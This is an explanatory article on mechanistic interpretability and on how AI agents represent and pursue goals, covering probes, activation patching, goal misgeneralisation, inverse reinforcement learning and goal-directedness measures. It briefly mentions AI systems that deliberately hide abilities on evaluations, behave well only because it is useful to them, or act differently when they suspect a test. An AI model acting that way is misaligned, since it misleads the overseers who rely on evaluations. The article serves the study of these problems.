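# How AI agents use internal representations of goals to produce behaviour

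## What would it mean for an AI system to represent a goal?

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes an environment, such as a video game, a warehouse floor or a computer's command line, and chooses actions in it. People who build and study agents tend to describe them by their goals, such as reaching a coin or fixing a bug. A goal in this sense is an outcome that the agent's actions serve even when circumstances change. For example, if someone blocks one route to the outcome, the agent takes another.

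That description leaves out what happens inside the agent. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a trained system's behaviour by its internal computations, study whether something inside the agent stands for the outcome and how it shapes the next action. These questions are hard because people specify how these systems learn but not what they learn, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

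Most agents of interest run on neural networks. A network's weights are the numbers set by training, and its activations are the numbers it computes from each input. Together they implement a policy, a rule that maps the agent's observations to the probabilities of its actions. Agents are usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions that led to reward become more probable. The reward function is in the training code, outside the network. Nobody writes a goal into the weights, and training keeps whatever weights score well. An internal representation of a goal, if there is one, is a pattern in the weights or activations that carries information about the goal outcome and that later computation can use.

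### Three robots in a corridor

Suppose a robot is trained in a corridor of nine cells, numbered from the left, with a charger in cell 8. The floor is white in cells 1 to 7, black in cell 8 and yellow in cell 9. The robot starts each attempt in a random cell, moves one cell at a time, and earns reward for stopping at the charger. Three training runs produce three robots that all get perfect scores but work differently inside.

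The target robot reads the charger's cell number from a ceiling camera and stores it in a memory slot, *t*. It then compares *t* with its own position, *p*. It moves right if *p* < *t*, moves left if *p* > *t*, and stops if they are equal.

The value robot senses only its own position. It stores a table with one number per cell: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 7. At each step it moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest number, and it stops when no neighbouring cell has a higher number than its current one. Cell 8 has the highest number, but no entry in the table is marked as a target.

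The reflex robot detects the colour of the floor beneath it and follows three rules. It goes right on white, stops on black, and goes left on yellow.

All three robots take the same steps from any starting cell, so watching them in training can't tell them apart. Their differences show up if we change the corridor or look inside the robots. Each robot starts in cell 1 in the two tests below.

| | Charger moves to cell 3, floor unchanged | Charger stays, cell 6 gets black paint | Smallest internal edit that sends the robot to cell 3 from any start |
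|---|---|---|---|
| Target robot | Stops at 3 | Stops at 8 | One number |
| Value robot | Walks past the charger to 8 | Stops at 8 | Five of the nine numbers |
| Reflex robot | Walks past the charger to 8 | Stops at 6 | None exists |

The last column needs explaining. If we hold the target robot's slot at 3, it walks to cell 3 from anywhere. The value robot has no such slot, and raising cell 3's entry to 9 brings it there only if it starts in cells 1 to 4. From cell 5 onwards, it still follows the old values to cell 8. To redirect it from every start, we have to make the values fall steadily from cell 3 to cell 9, which takes at least five changes. Cell 3 looks the same to the reflex robot as cells 2 and 4, so no change to its three colour rules can make it stop there.

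A trained agent might store a goal as an explicit target, store it implicitly in values, or not store it at all. Real networks can mix these. For example, a network might compute a new table of values from an explicit target each time the target moves.

A system can also store a goal explicitly without pursuing it flexibly. Psychologists have long tested for goals by moving the reward. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a version with a rat in a maze. If the water moves and the rat, after minimal training, stops going to the old place, experimenters count the behaviour as goal-directed; otherwise, they count it as habit. The value robot fails this test. A target robot would also fail if it had no camera and training had permanently fixed the number 8 in its slot, even though its target would be explicit. The test detects whether a system combines its goal with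 new knowledge, not where the goal is stored. Abel and Ho regard combining a goal with new knowledge as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour.

### Reading a network and editing it

A real network has thousands or millions of unlabelled activations, and researchers must find out which of them carry which information. The most common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from activations. To build one for the charger's position, a researcher would run a robot many times with the charger in different cells, record the network's activations, and fit a simple function from those activations to the cell number. If the function predicts the cell accurately on new runs, the position is decodable from the activations.

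A network may not use the information that a probe can decode from it. Suppose the reflex robot's camera also captures the charger, and some of its activations vary with the charger's position, but none of its three rules uses them. A probe could recover the position from those activations, yet the robot would still walk past the charger. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) treats this disconnect as a main limitation of the method. A probe also shows only how easily information can be read at a given point in the network, not whether the network has gained any, because the raw input always contains at least as much information about the charger as any activation computed from it. A powerful enough probe may even work out the position itself, so researchers prefer simple probes and compare their accuracy with that of probes trained on random labels.

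Researchers have to intervene on a network to find out what information it uses. In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies some activations from one run into the other. If the target robot's slot is copied from a run with the charger in cell 3 into a run with the charger in cell 8, the robot walks to cell 3. Copying the reflex robot's unused charger activations in the same way does not change its behaviour.

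A steering vector is a direction added to a network's activations to change its behaviour in a particular way. Researchers commonly compute the vector *v* by averaging the activations *h* over examples of a wanted behaviour and subtracting the average over examples of an unwanted one. They then replace *h* with *h* + α*v* while the network runs, where α sets the strength. Adding −5 to the target robot's slot is a simple example of steering. If steering changes behaviour as predicted, that is evidence of causal influence, though Barez and colleagues warn that a vector can also work through pathways the network does not normally use.

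The information that can be decoded from a network's activations can differ from the information the network uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested this in a vision transformer trained to count simple shapes. The network cuts a picture into patches, carries activations for each patch through twelve layers, and reads its answer off one extra summary token. Huang and Chang copied the activations of a shape in a two-shape picture onto the same shape in a one-shape picture. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from one to two, even though probes could recover the count from those patches only poorly. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the same kind of patch with over 90 per cent accuracy, but copying the activations did not change the answer. The pattern held across 20 pairs of pictures. This is one small network on an artificial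 task, so the result does not show how common such mismatches are. It does show that they occur in both directions, so neither a probe's success nor its failure settles whether a network uses the information.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap after splitting a language model's activations into separate features. Switching off features that both the probe and the model used flipped the model's output far more often than switching off the same number of features that only the probe used.

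### Goals, beliefs, values and plans

An agent might represent beliefs, values and plans as well as goals when choosing an action. The target robot represents its goal as *t* and its belief about its own position as *p*. A value is an estimate of how good a state or option is by the agent's own standard, like an entry in the value robot's table. A plan is a represented sequence of future actions that influences the action taken now. None of the three robots has a plan, because each chooses only its next step.

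Different combinations of belief and goal can produce the same behaviour. If the target robot's slot is fixed at 8 but its position sensor reads five too high, it will stop in cell 3, just as a robot with an accurate sensor and a target of 3 would. If the faulty sensor is then repaired, the first robot will move to cell 8. Attributing a goal to an agent therefore requires forming some view of its beliefs at the same time.

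In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) define a policy as planning towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. They use the example of PlaNet, which is built with separate learned models to estimate the current state, predict the next state and estimate reward. It generates many action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and adds up the estimated rewards. They allow that a single undivided network could plan this way implicitly, but leave open how far existing networks do.

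Agents built on language models, which are networks trained to predict text, complicate the question because their goals usually come from the prompt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, for example, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) instruct a model to walk to a marked square on a text map. The network has to carry this goal in its activations during the run, and anyone can change it by editing a sentence, whereas a goal acquired in training is stored in the weights and persists from one prompt to the next. A model can have both kinds of goal, since it presumably obeys a prompt because training gave it some disposition to follow instructions. Ngo and colleagues note that InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French, and they take this to suggest a learned representation of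 obedience. They may be right, but the evidence is behavioural and doesn't show where in the network to look for that representation.

### Where the question came from

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) set out much of the current framing of this question in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They distinguish the purpose something was made for from any goal it pursues itself. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, as its designer intended, but it runs no procedure aimed at that outcome. They call a system an "optimiser" only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. If training produces such a network, they call it a mesa-optimiser and its objective a mesa-objective, which may differ from the objective used in training. In their hypothetical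 example, an agent trained in mazes where every door is red may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and only a maze with blue doors would show which.

The definition concerns internal structure, so we cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a system meets it. Of the robots, the value robot comes closest to being an optimiser, even though it stores no target, because it compares options and takes the one that scores highest. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

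*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) turned the idea into a proposal for making AI safe. If an advanced AI contains a general search process that can take different targets, and a concept that matches what its designers want, the designers could find both and make the concept the target of the search. If this worked, it would remove what Hubinger and colleagues call the inner alignment problem, the gap between the objective used in training and the one the network ends up with. The designers would still have to choose the right target.

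The plan suits the target robot, but critics commenting on the post doubted that capable systems would resemble that robot. One pointed to the chess engine Stockfish, whose search depends on specialised rules for judging whether a move helps to win. Those rules would no longer be useful if its goal were to maximise its number of pawns. Responding to a related objection, Wentworth argued that many shortcuts depend on the environment and work for any goal in it, as straight-line distance does in a maze, and that people take on arbitrary new jobs all the time. The disagreement is over how much of a capable agent's machinery is specific to its goal, and experiments can provide evidence about this.

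By 2023, researchers on the Alignment Forum, where Wentworth's post appeared, were treating how to detect objectives as a problem in its own right. One proposal there defined an internal objective as the criterion an agent's action-selecting machinery uses to pick actions that lead to its target outcome. An overseer would look for activations that this machinery uses and that track the target's current location. The proposal acknowledged that these properties are weak. An agent also uses a wall's location to choose a route, but the wall is not its goal. The proposal also had no method for finding the action-selecting machinery.

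### Predicting behaviour in new situations

The practical reason to look inside an agent is to predict what it will do in situations its training did not cover. Suppose the corridor is extended to twelve cells and a robot starts in cell 12. A target robot, even one whose slot permanently holds 8, compares 12 with 8 and heads left. The value robot has no entry for cell 12, so we can't predict what it will do there. This robot and the one with the permanent 8 behave identically in the original corridor, so predicting the difference requires knowing how they work.

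In goal misgeneralisation, an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation, after training in which the intended and unintended goals coincided. The value robot that passes the charger and goes to cell 8 is a small example. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent avoided obstacles as skilfully as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the concept beyond reinforcement learning and add the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the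 intended goal in the new setting.

The CoinRun agent also shows that inspecting an agent's internals can mislead an observer about its goal. Its training method uses two learned components, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the value of each state. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, so an observer who read those values as the agent's goal would have expected it to stop there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases. The critic's estimates had guided the actor's training but played no part in choosing its actions afterwards.

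Misreading an agent's goal would matter more if the agent were more capable. Ngo and colleagues observe that if an agent plans with a biased estimate of reward, improving its predictions of the world may make matters worse, because it then pursues the wrong goal more effectively. Arghal and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can mislead, since an agent may fail one because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and an agent with unwanted goals may behave well because doing so is useful to it. Project Telos, a research effort to detect goals in AI systems, suggests how internal evidence could help when an agent fails a test, since an agent that seems lost may turn out to encode its distance to some other target quite coherently.

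It is an open question how much of this carries over from corridors to real agents. Other open questions are how far behaviour alone can narrow down an agent's goal, whether researchers can give a trained network a new goal by editing it, and, if a network does represent a goal, how that leads to a sequence of actions. For language-model agents, researchers can also ask what the agents encode about their goal and surroundings, whether that information controls what they do, and whether they contain anything like the value robot's table. It is harder to say whether a goal acquired in training can be found inside them at all. A more basic question is whether there is always a fact about which goal an agent has.

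## How much can behaviour alone reveal about an agent's goals?

An observer who cannot see inside an agent can still watch its actions and ask which goal would explain them. Inverse reinforcement learning formalises this by looking for a reward function that would make the agent's policy optimal. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, from a reward function to a policy. The reward function that the observer attributes to the agent need not match the one in the training code. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the problem in 2000, noted that many reward functions may fit the same behaviour.

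In the nine-cell corridor, different reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Suppose a robot walks to the charger in cell 8 from wherever it starts and stays there, and each step of delay makes a reward worth 10 per cent less. One reward function that fits gives 1 point for every step spent in cell 8 and nothing elsewhere. Another also gives half a point for every step spent in cell 4. A robot with this second reward function would still walk through cell 4 to the charger, because staying in cell 4 is worth 5 points in the long run and going on is worth 7.29. A third reward function gives zero everywhere, and it fits too because it makes all behaviour equally good.

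The observer can tell the first two reward functions apart by changing the corridor. If the charger is eight steps beyond cell 4 instead of four, continuing to the charger is worth only 4.78 points. A robot that starts in cell 1 with the second reward function will now stop in cell 4, while one with the first will keep walking.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much an observer could learn about an agent's rewards by changing the environment in this way. Some ambiguity always remains, because multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change the agent's choices in any environment. If the reward is constant, the agent may do anything. Otherwise, an observer who can build any environment from a given set of states can recover the rewards to any desired precision,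 apart from this scaling and shifting.

The procedure has two stages. In the first, the observer pairs up the states and lets the agent choose whether to stay in its current state or move to the other one in the pair. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar series of rounds finds the worst. In the second stage, for every remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The observer adjusts α until the agent is close to indifferent. If that happens at α = 0.3, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

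This result needs strong assumptions. The agent must behave optimally in every environment and keep the same reward function throughout, and the observer must see what it would do in every state. Amin and Singh consider unlimited control over the environment unrealistic. They also simulated an observer who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid, where one cell was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the largest error in any cell's estimated reward averaged more than 5 points, even with the best of the many analyses they tried.

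The assumption that the agent acts optimally is the hardest to defend for a trained network. If the observer allows for mistakes, many more reward functions fit the behaviour. For example, a robot that stops in cell 4, halfway to a charger, might value that cell or might just be bad at reaching chargers.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

An observer can also start from a proposed goal and ask how strongly an agent's behaviour supports it, without assuming that the agent pursues it perfectly. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of this support called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. MEG measures how much better an observer can predict the agent's behaviour by assuming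 that it pursues a given utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, than by assuming that it acts at random.

To predict actions from a goal, the observer needs some idea of how competently the agent pursues it. MacDermott and colleagues cover every level of competence. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, they take the policy that achieves it while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. (Entropy is a measure of this randomness.) The result is a family of model agents that runs from consistent failure, through random behaviour, to consistent success. MEG uses the member of the family that best predicts the real agent:

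MEG = max over *m* of the average of Σ [log *m*(*d* | *o*) − log(1/*n*)]

Here *m* is a model agent, *d* is the action the real agent took, *o* is what it observed and *n* is the number of actions it could have taken. The sum is over the real agent's decisions, and the average is over its actual behaviour.

In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid with cheese to its left or right. It can tell which side the cheese is on, and it makes one move. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Each model mouse goes towards the cheese with a fixed probability. If the real mouse does so 80 per cent of the time, the best model has a probability of 0.8. This model gives the real mouse's moves an average log probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19.

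| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | Best prediction from the goal | Random prediction | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | −0.50 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |

MEG measures the weight of evidence for the goal. The 80 per cent mouse scores 0.19, which means that each of its moves favours the cheese hypothesis over coin-flipping by a factor of about 1.2 on average. Over 20 moves, the factor grows to about 47. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases.

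Since MEG depends only on behaviour, the target robot, the value robot and the reflex robot would all get the same score in their training corridor. The score also depends on which outcomes the observer thinks to measure. If the observer overlooks the outcome that matters to the agent, MEG may be misleadingly low. Any agent that behaves predictably also gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking exactly the actions it takes, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would be uninformative.

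### Unwilling or unable?

A mouse that reaches the cheese only 80 per cent of the time may be mildly interested in cheese, or it may have a poor sense of smell. MEG does not distinguish between these explanations. Arghal and colleagues faced the same ambiguity with their language-model agent, which did worse on harder grids but coped with changes that didn't affect difficulty.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with the problem by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

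GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance)

Suppose random stacking produces a 15 cm tower and a model's abilities would let it build an 18 cm one. If the model builds a 16.5 cm tower, halfway between the two, its goal-directedness (GD) is 0.5. A weak model can score 1 by making full use of its abilities.

To estimate how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities, Everitt and colleagues split each task into subtasks and test the model on each one separately. All their tasks involve three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm tall.

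| Task | What the model has to do | Separate ability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the two tallest | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, as equal as possible | Listing arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Build those two towers despite slips and distractions | The same three, plus building a specified arrangement |
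| Combined | Do all this with blocks of unknown height | All five |

In the information-gathering task, each measurement has a random error, typically about a tenth of the block's height, and the model can take any number of measurements. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors over many attempts. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times. Each time, they added errors from this record to the blocks' true heights, stacked the two blocks that now seemed tallest, and noted the tower's true height. The average of these tower heights shows how well the model would do in the tower task if it measured as carefully there as it did when measuring was its only task.

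Eight models were tested in March and April 2025: three Gemini models from Google DeepMind, three GPT models from OpenAI and two Claude models from Anthropic. Most did not make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure each several times, and then continued without doing so.

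The scores did not depend on ability alone. OpenAI's GPT-4 models were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, but they did no better than the others in the plan-and-execute task, so they got lower scores. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a fairly stable property. Longer prompts do not fully explain the shortfall, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the subtasks one by one in a single long conversation than they did on the undivided task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance at information gathering, but it remained far below what its abilities allowed. Much stronger models have since replaced all eight, so the method is now of more interest than the scores.

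The method assumes that models try harder on short subtasks than on long tasks. If a model makes little effort on either, the researchers will underestimate its abilities and overestimate its goal-directedness. A model that deliberately hid an ability would distort the score in the same way. A low score is also ambiguous, because the tests cover only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained these models to keep their output short, so a model that stops measuring early might be serving that second goal rather than neglecting the first. Some models also suspect that they are being tested, which weakens inferences from any test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that this suspicion had shaped the model's choices in 43 per cent of audit transcripts from Claude Mythos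 5.2, released in November 2026.

### How far observation constrains prediction

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment, because its actions also depend on its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove how much the observer can infer under favourable assumptions in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume the agent acts as if it maximises expected utility according to an internal model of cause and effect, and that the observer can see the utility it obtains. They also assume the agent is "grounded", meaning its internal model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer watches it.

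The paper's example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Patients have one of two blood pressure levels, A or B, and 40 per cent are at level A. At that level, treatment 1 works for every patient and treatment 0 works for half. If everyone starts taking a second drug that fixes blood pressure at level A, past observations show how the 40 per cent who would have been at level A anyway will respond, but not how the other 60 per cent will. Treatment 1 could therefore work for anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent of all patients, and treatment 0 for anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent.

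The AI's own estimate of treatment 1's advantage could lie anywhere between −40 and +80 percentage points, so the observer cannot rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit all the observations equally well. In the new environment, the first model gives treatment 1 a success rate of 80 per cent and treatment 0 a rate of 20 per cent, while the second gives treatment 1 a rate of 40 per cent and treatment 0 a rate of 80 per cent.

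The same reasoning gives a general rule. Suppose that outcomes are either successes or failures, that the new environment fixes some variable at the value *z*, and that the agent receives no other information before it acts. The observer can be sure that the agent will prefer action *a* to action *b* exactly when

*P*ₐ(*z* and success) > *P*_b(*z* and success) + 1 − *P*_b(*z*)

where *P*ₐ and *P*_b are the probabilities in the original environment when the agent takes each action. The left side is the worst case for *a*, and the right side is the best case for *b*. The term 1 − *P*_b(*z*) covers the cases that the observer never saw at *z*. If *z* was common in training, this term is small and the observer may be able to make a prediction. As *z* becomes rarer, the term approaches 1, and the observer can no longer rule out anything. A coin away from the end of a CoinRun level is an extreme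 case, since the original training levels never contained one.

Observing the agent in several environments tightens these bounds. But if the agent learns only that part of its environment has changed, not how, the observer can't rule out any action, however much earlier behaviour they have seen.

All of this assumes that the observer can see the utility the agent maximises. If the agent instead pursues a proxy, and the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to that utility, prediction again becomes impossible. Knowing something about the relation helps a little. In the medical example, suppose the AI counts at least 90 per cent of real successes as successes by its own standard. The advantage of treatment 1 could then be as low as −64 points, and that of treatment 0 as low as −82.

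Amin and Singh assume the agent's beliefs are correct and try to infer its goal, whereas Bellot and colleagues mostly assume its goal is known and try to infer its beliefs. Someone studying a trained network may know neither. However, the bounds are worst cases, because they allow for every internal model that fits the data. Training may make some of these models far more likely than others.

### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

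*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) uses variations on the mouse and cheese example to argue that behavioural measures also depend on how the observer chooses to describe the situation.

In the first case, the grid contains no cheese. Every strategy is then equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random behaves just like one doing its best to find cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that, without further qualification, the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

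MacDermott and colleagues had already proved a result (Proposition 3.3) that rules out this conclusion. If an agent's decisions cannot affect the utility, then all policies achieve the same average utility. The most random of these policies chooses uniformly among all actions, so it is the only model agent in the family. It predicts exactly as well as random guessing, so MEG is zero for every possible behaviour, and the mouse without cheese does not count as pursuing it.

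Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score available in that grid. They say a score of zero shows only that the mouse's MEG is zero, not that the mouse lacks the goal. They are right, but MacDermott and colleagues agree that a lack of evidence does not imply a lack of goal-directedness. The example is a problem only for someone who thinks MEG measures the goal itself. A mouse that loves cheese and one that is indifferent to it may behave identically where there is no cheese, and a measure of behavioural evidence should then give them the same score.

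The second case replaces the mouse with a stone. A stone can't move, so its behaviour is again both random and optimal. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that Proposition 3.3 may cover this case. They also suggest that the approach of Everitt and colleagues could help in principle, because it accounts for the stone's lack of ability. However, GD is undefined for a stone, because full use of its abilities achieves no more than random behaviour and the formula then divides zero by zero.

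In the third case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that Proposition 3.3 covers this case, since the mouse's choices can lead to different states that happen to have the same utility. As stated, the proposition requires that the choices have no causal path to the utility, but its proof relies only on every policy having the same average utility, which is also true here. MEG is therefore zero if the proposed goal is to end up in the black hole, but it can be positive if the goal is to reach it by the left-hand route. This part of the objection still stands, because the observer has to decide which goal to test.

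Goals that differ only in detail are especially hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, any food, or cheese to eat later. A tennis player might aim to win, or to win by a certain margin. An observer can always add another condition to a proposed goal and get a slightly different goal that may fit the same behaviour.

One of MacDermott and colleagues' own experiments shows that a goal narrower than the real one can explain an agent's behaviour very well. They computed optimal policies for an agent in a small grid world with a cliff, and varied the size of the goal region from one to four squares. When they measured each policy against the real goal, the score fell from 37.8 for one square to 18.9 for four. When they instead searched for the utility function that best explained each policy, the larger regions scored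 about as high as the single square, because the agent had headed for the nearest squares of the region.

The observer can often separate two such goals by experiment, for example by swapping the cheese for bread. This is Amin and Singh's method, and it works for any pair of goals that would lead to different behaviour in some environment the observer can build. But their guarantee covers only a fixed list of states, and someone has to decide whether cheddar and mozzarella count as different states. In practice, the observer can stop once the remaining candidate goals predict the same behaviour in every situation that matters. This is reasonable when studying a mouse, but less reassuring for an AI system whose developers cannot list the situations that will matter.

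Rajcic and Søgaard describe a further difficulty that arises with two mice. If each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, the observer has to model each mouse's reasoning about the other, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They are still open to using behavioural measures as practical tools in suitable settings, provided that researchers state the assumptions behind them.

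### What an internal account would have to add

When several goals fit an agent's behaviour, an explanation of its internals would have to identify which of the competing variables its computation uses. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that researchers who understood a network's algorithms might be able to do this in a way that held up when the environment changed. In 2024, however, they judged behavioural methods more tractable. They also propose combining the two approaches by computing maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) for utility functions that take the network's activations as input.

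An internal account would also have to separate goals from beliefs and abilities. If a researcher could read from the medical AI's activations what it predicts for the 60 per cent of patients whom the second drug moves to level A, they would know which treatment it will choose. For the block-stacking models, activations might show whether a model had formed a good estimate of a block's height but failed to act on it, or had never formed one.

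Finally, the account would need a test that goes beyond decoding. Rajcic and Søgaard trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which of two tasks it had learned, but the classifiers did no better than chance. They doubt that goals have a recognisable internal form. A researcher who claims to have found a goal's internal form should be able to change it without changing the agent's beliefs or skills, and predict where the agent will go instead.

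## Can an agent be given a different goal by editing its network?

Researchers have tried to give game-playing agents new goals by editing their networks. These agents include a maze-solving network, which one group trained and another analysed in 2023, and an agent from 2025 that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. Changing a single activation in the maze network often sent the agent somewhere new. Editing activations in the Craftax agent did not give it new goals, but replacing 1 per cent or less of its weights did.

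### A mouse with two goals

Langosco and colleagues, whose CoinRun agent ran past the coin, also trained agents to solve mazes. The agent appears on screen as a mouse that starts in the bottom-left corner and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. At each step it sees the whole maze as a small colour picture, and it has no memory of earlier steps. After training in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner, the mouse went to that corner wherever the cheese was.

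They also trained versions of the mouse with the cheese placed anywhere within a larger region around that corner. The larger the region, the better the mouse was at finding cheese in the rest of the maze, but it still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the version trained with a region of 5 by 5 squares. Its network has 3.5 million weights. In training, this mouse had to find the cheese within the region to earn its reward, so going to the corner was not enough. When the cheese was outside the region, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and headed for the top right.

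To find out what tipped the balance, Mini and colleagues ran the network in 10,000 random mazes. They kept about 5,000 in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the mouse had to choose between the two destinations. The square where the two routes part is called the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes, so an observer who always predicted "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model was right 82.4 per cent of the time. It used three distances:

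- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner

The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese as each of these distances grew. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has at least two goals and that the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues.

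The second distance's influence is surprising, because only the number of steps affects how soon the mouse gets its reward. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby triggers the mouse to pursue it. The evidence that the second distance matters is weaker than for the other two. Leaving it out lowers the accuracy only to 81.7 per cent. When Mini and colleagues checked 13 versions of the network, the other two distances discouraged cheese-seeking in all of them, but the second had no effect in three and encouraged it in one.

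### The cheese channels

The maze network is convolutional, which means each layer turns the picture into a stack of grids called channels. Each channel keeps the layout of the picture, so activations in the top left of the grid respond mainly to the top left of the maze. One layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 activations in all. When Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around, a patch of distinctive activations moved with it in 11 of these channels.

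To test whether the network uses these channels to locate the cheese, they then used activation patching, replacing the activations in the 11 channels with those from a different maze. If the channels affect behaviour only through the cheese's position, the replacement should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, even though the walls differ. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

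A second test averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes, and included 11 randomly chosen channels for comparison.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position made a difference only in the cheese-tracking channels. But replacing those channels had more than two-thirds of its full effect even when the cheese was in the same place, so they must carry something else that influences the mouse. Mini and colleagues accept that these results are weaker than they would expect if the channels only tracked cheese. They point out that the average can be the same for many trivial changes as for a few important ones. Most squares in a maze are corridors, where the mouse has little to decide.

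### Sending the mouse somewhere else

Next, Mini and colleagues tried to redirect the mouse. They chose a spot in the maze and set the activation at the matching position in channel 55, one of the cheese-tracking channels, to 5.5. The rest of the network ran as usual. The mouse often went to the chosen area and ignored the real cheese. It still found its way through the maze to get there, so the edit had changed its destination without damaging its ability to navigate.

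To measure how well this worked, they calculated what they call the normalised path probability. For a target *n* steps away, they took the probability that the network gives to the correct move at each step of the shortest path, and averaged these probabilities geometrically:

*P* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

This is the typical probability of making the right move at each step, so it allows a fair comparison between near and distant targets. A mouse that picked at random from its five possible actions would score 0.2.

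Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and targeted every open square in turn. In 13 by 13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit.

Small differences in this score compound over a long path. A mouse that scores 0.647 has a 1.3 per cent chance of walking a ten-step path without a wrong move, while one that scores 0.695 has a 2.6 per cent chance. A mouse can also reach the target after a detour, so its chance of eventually getting there is higher.

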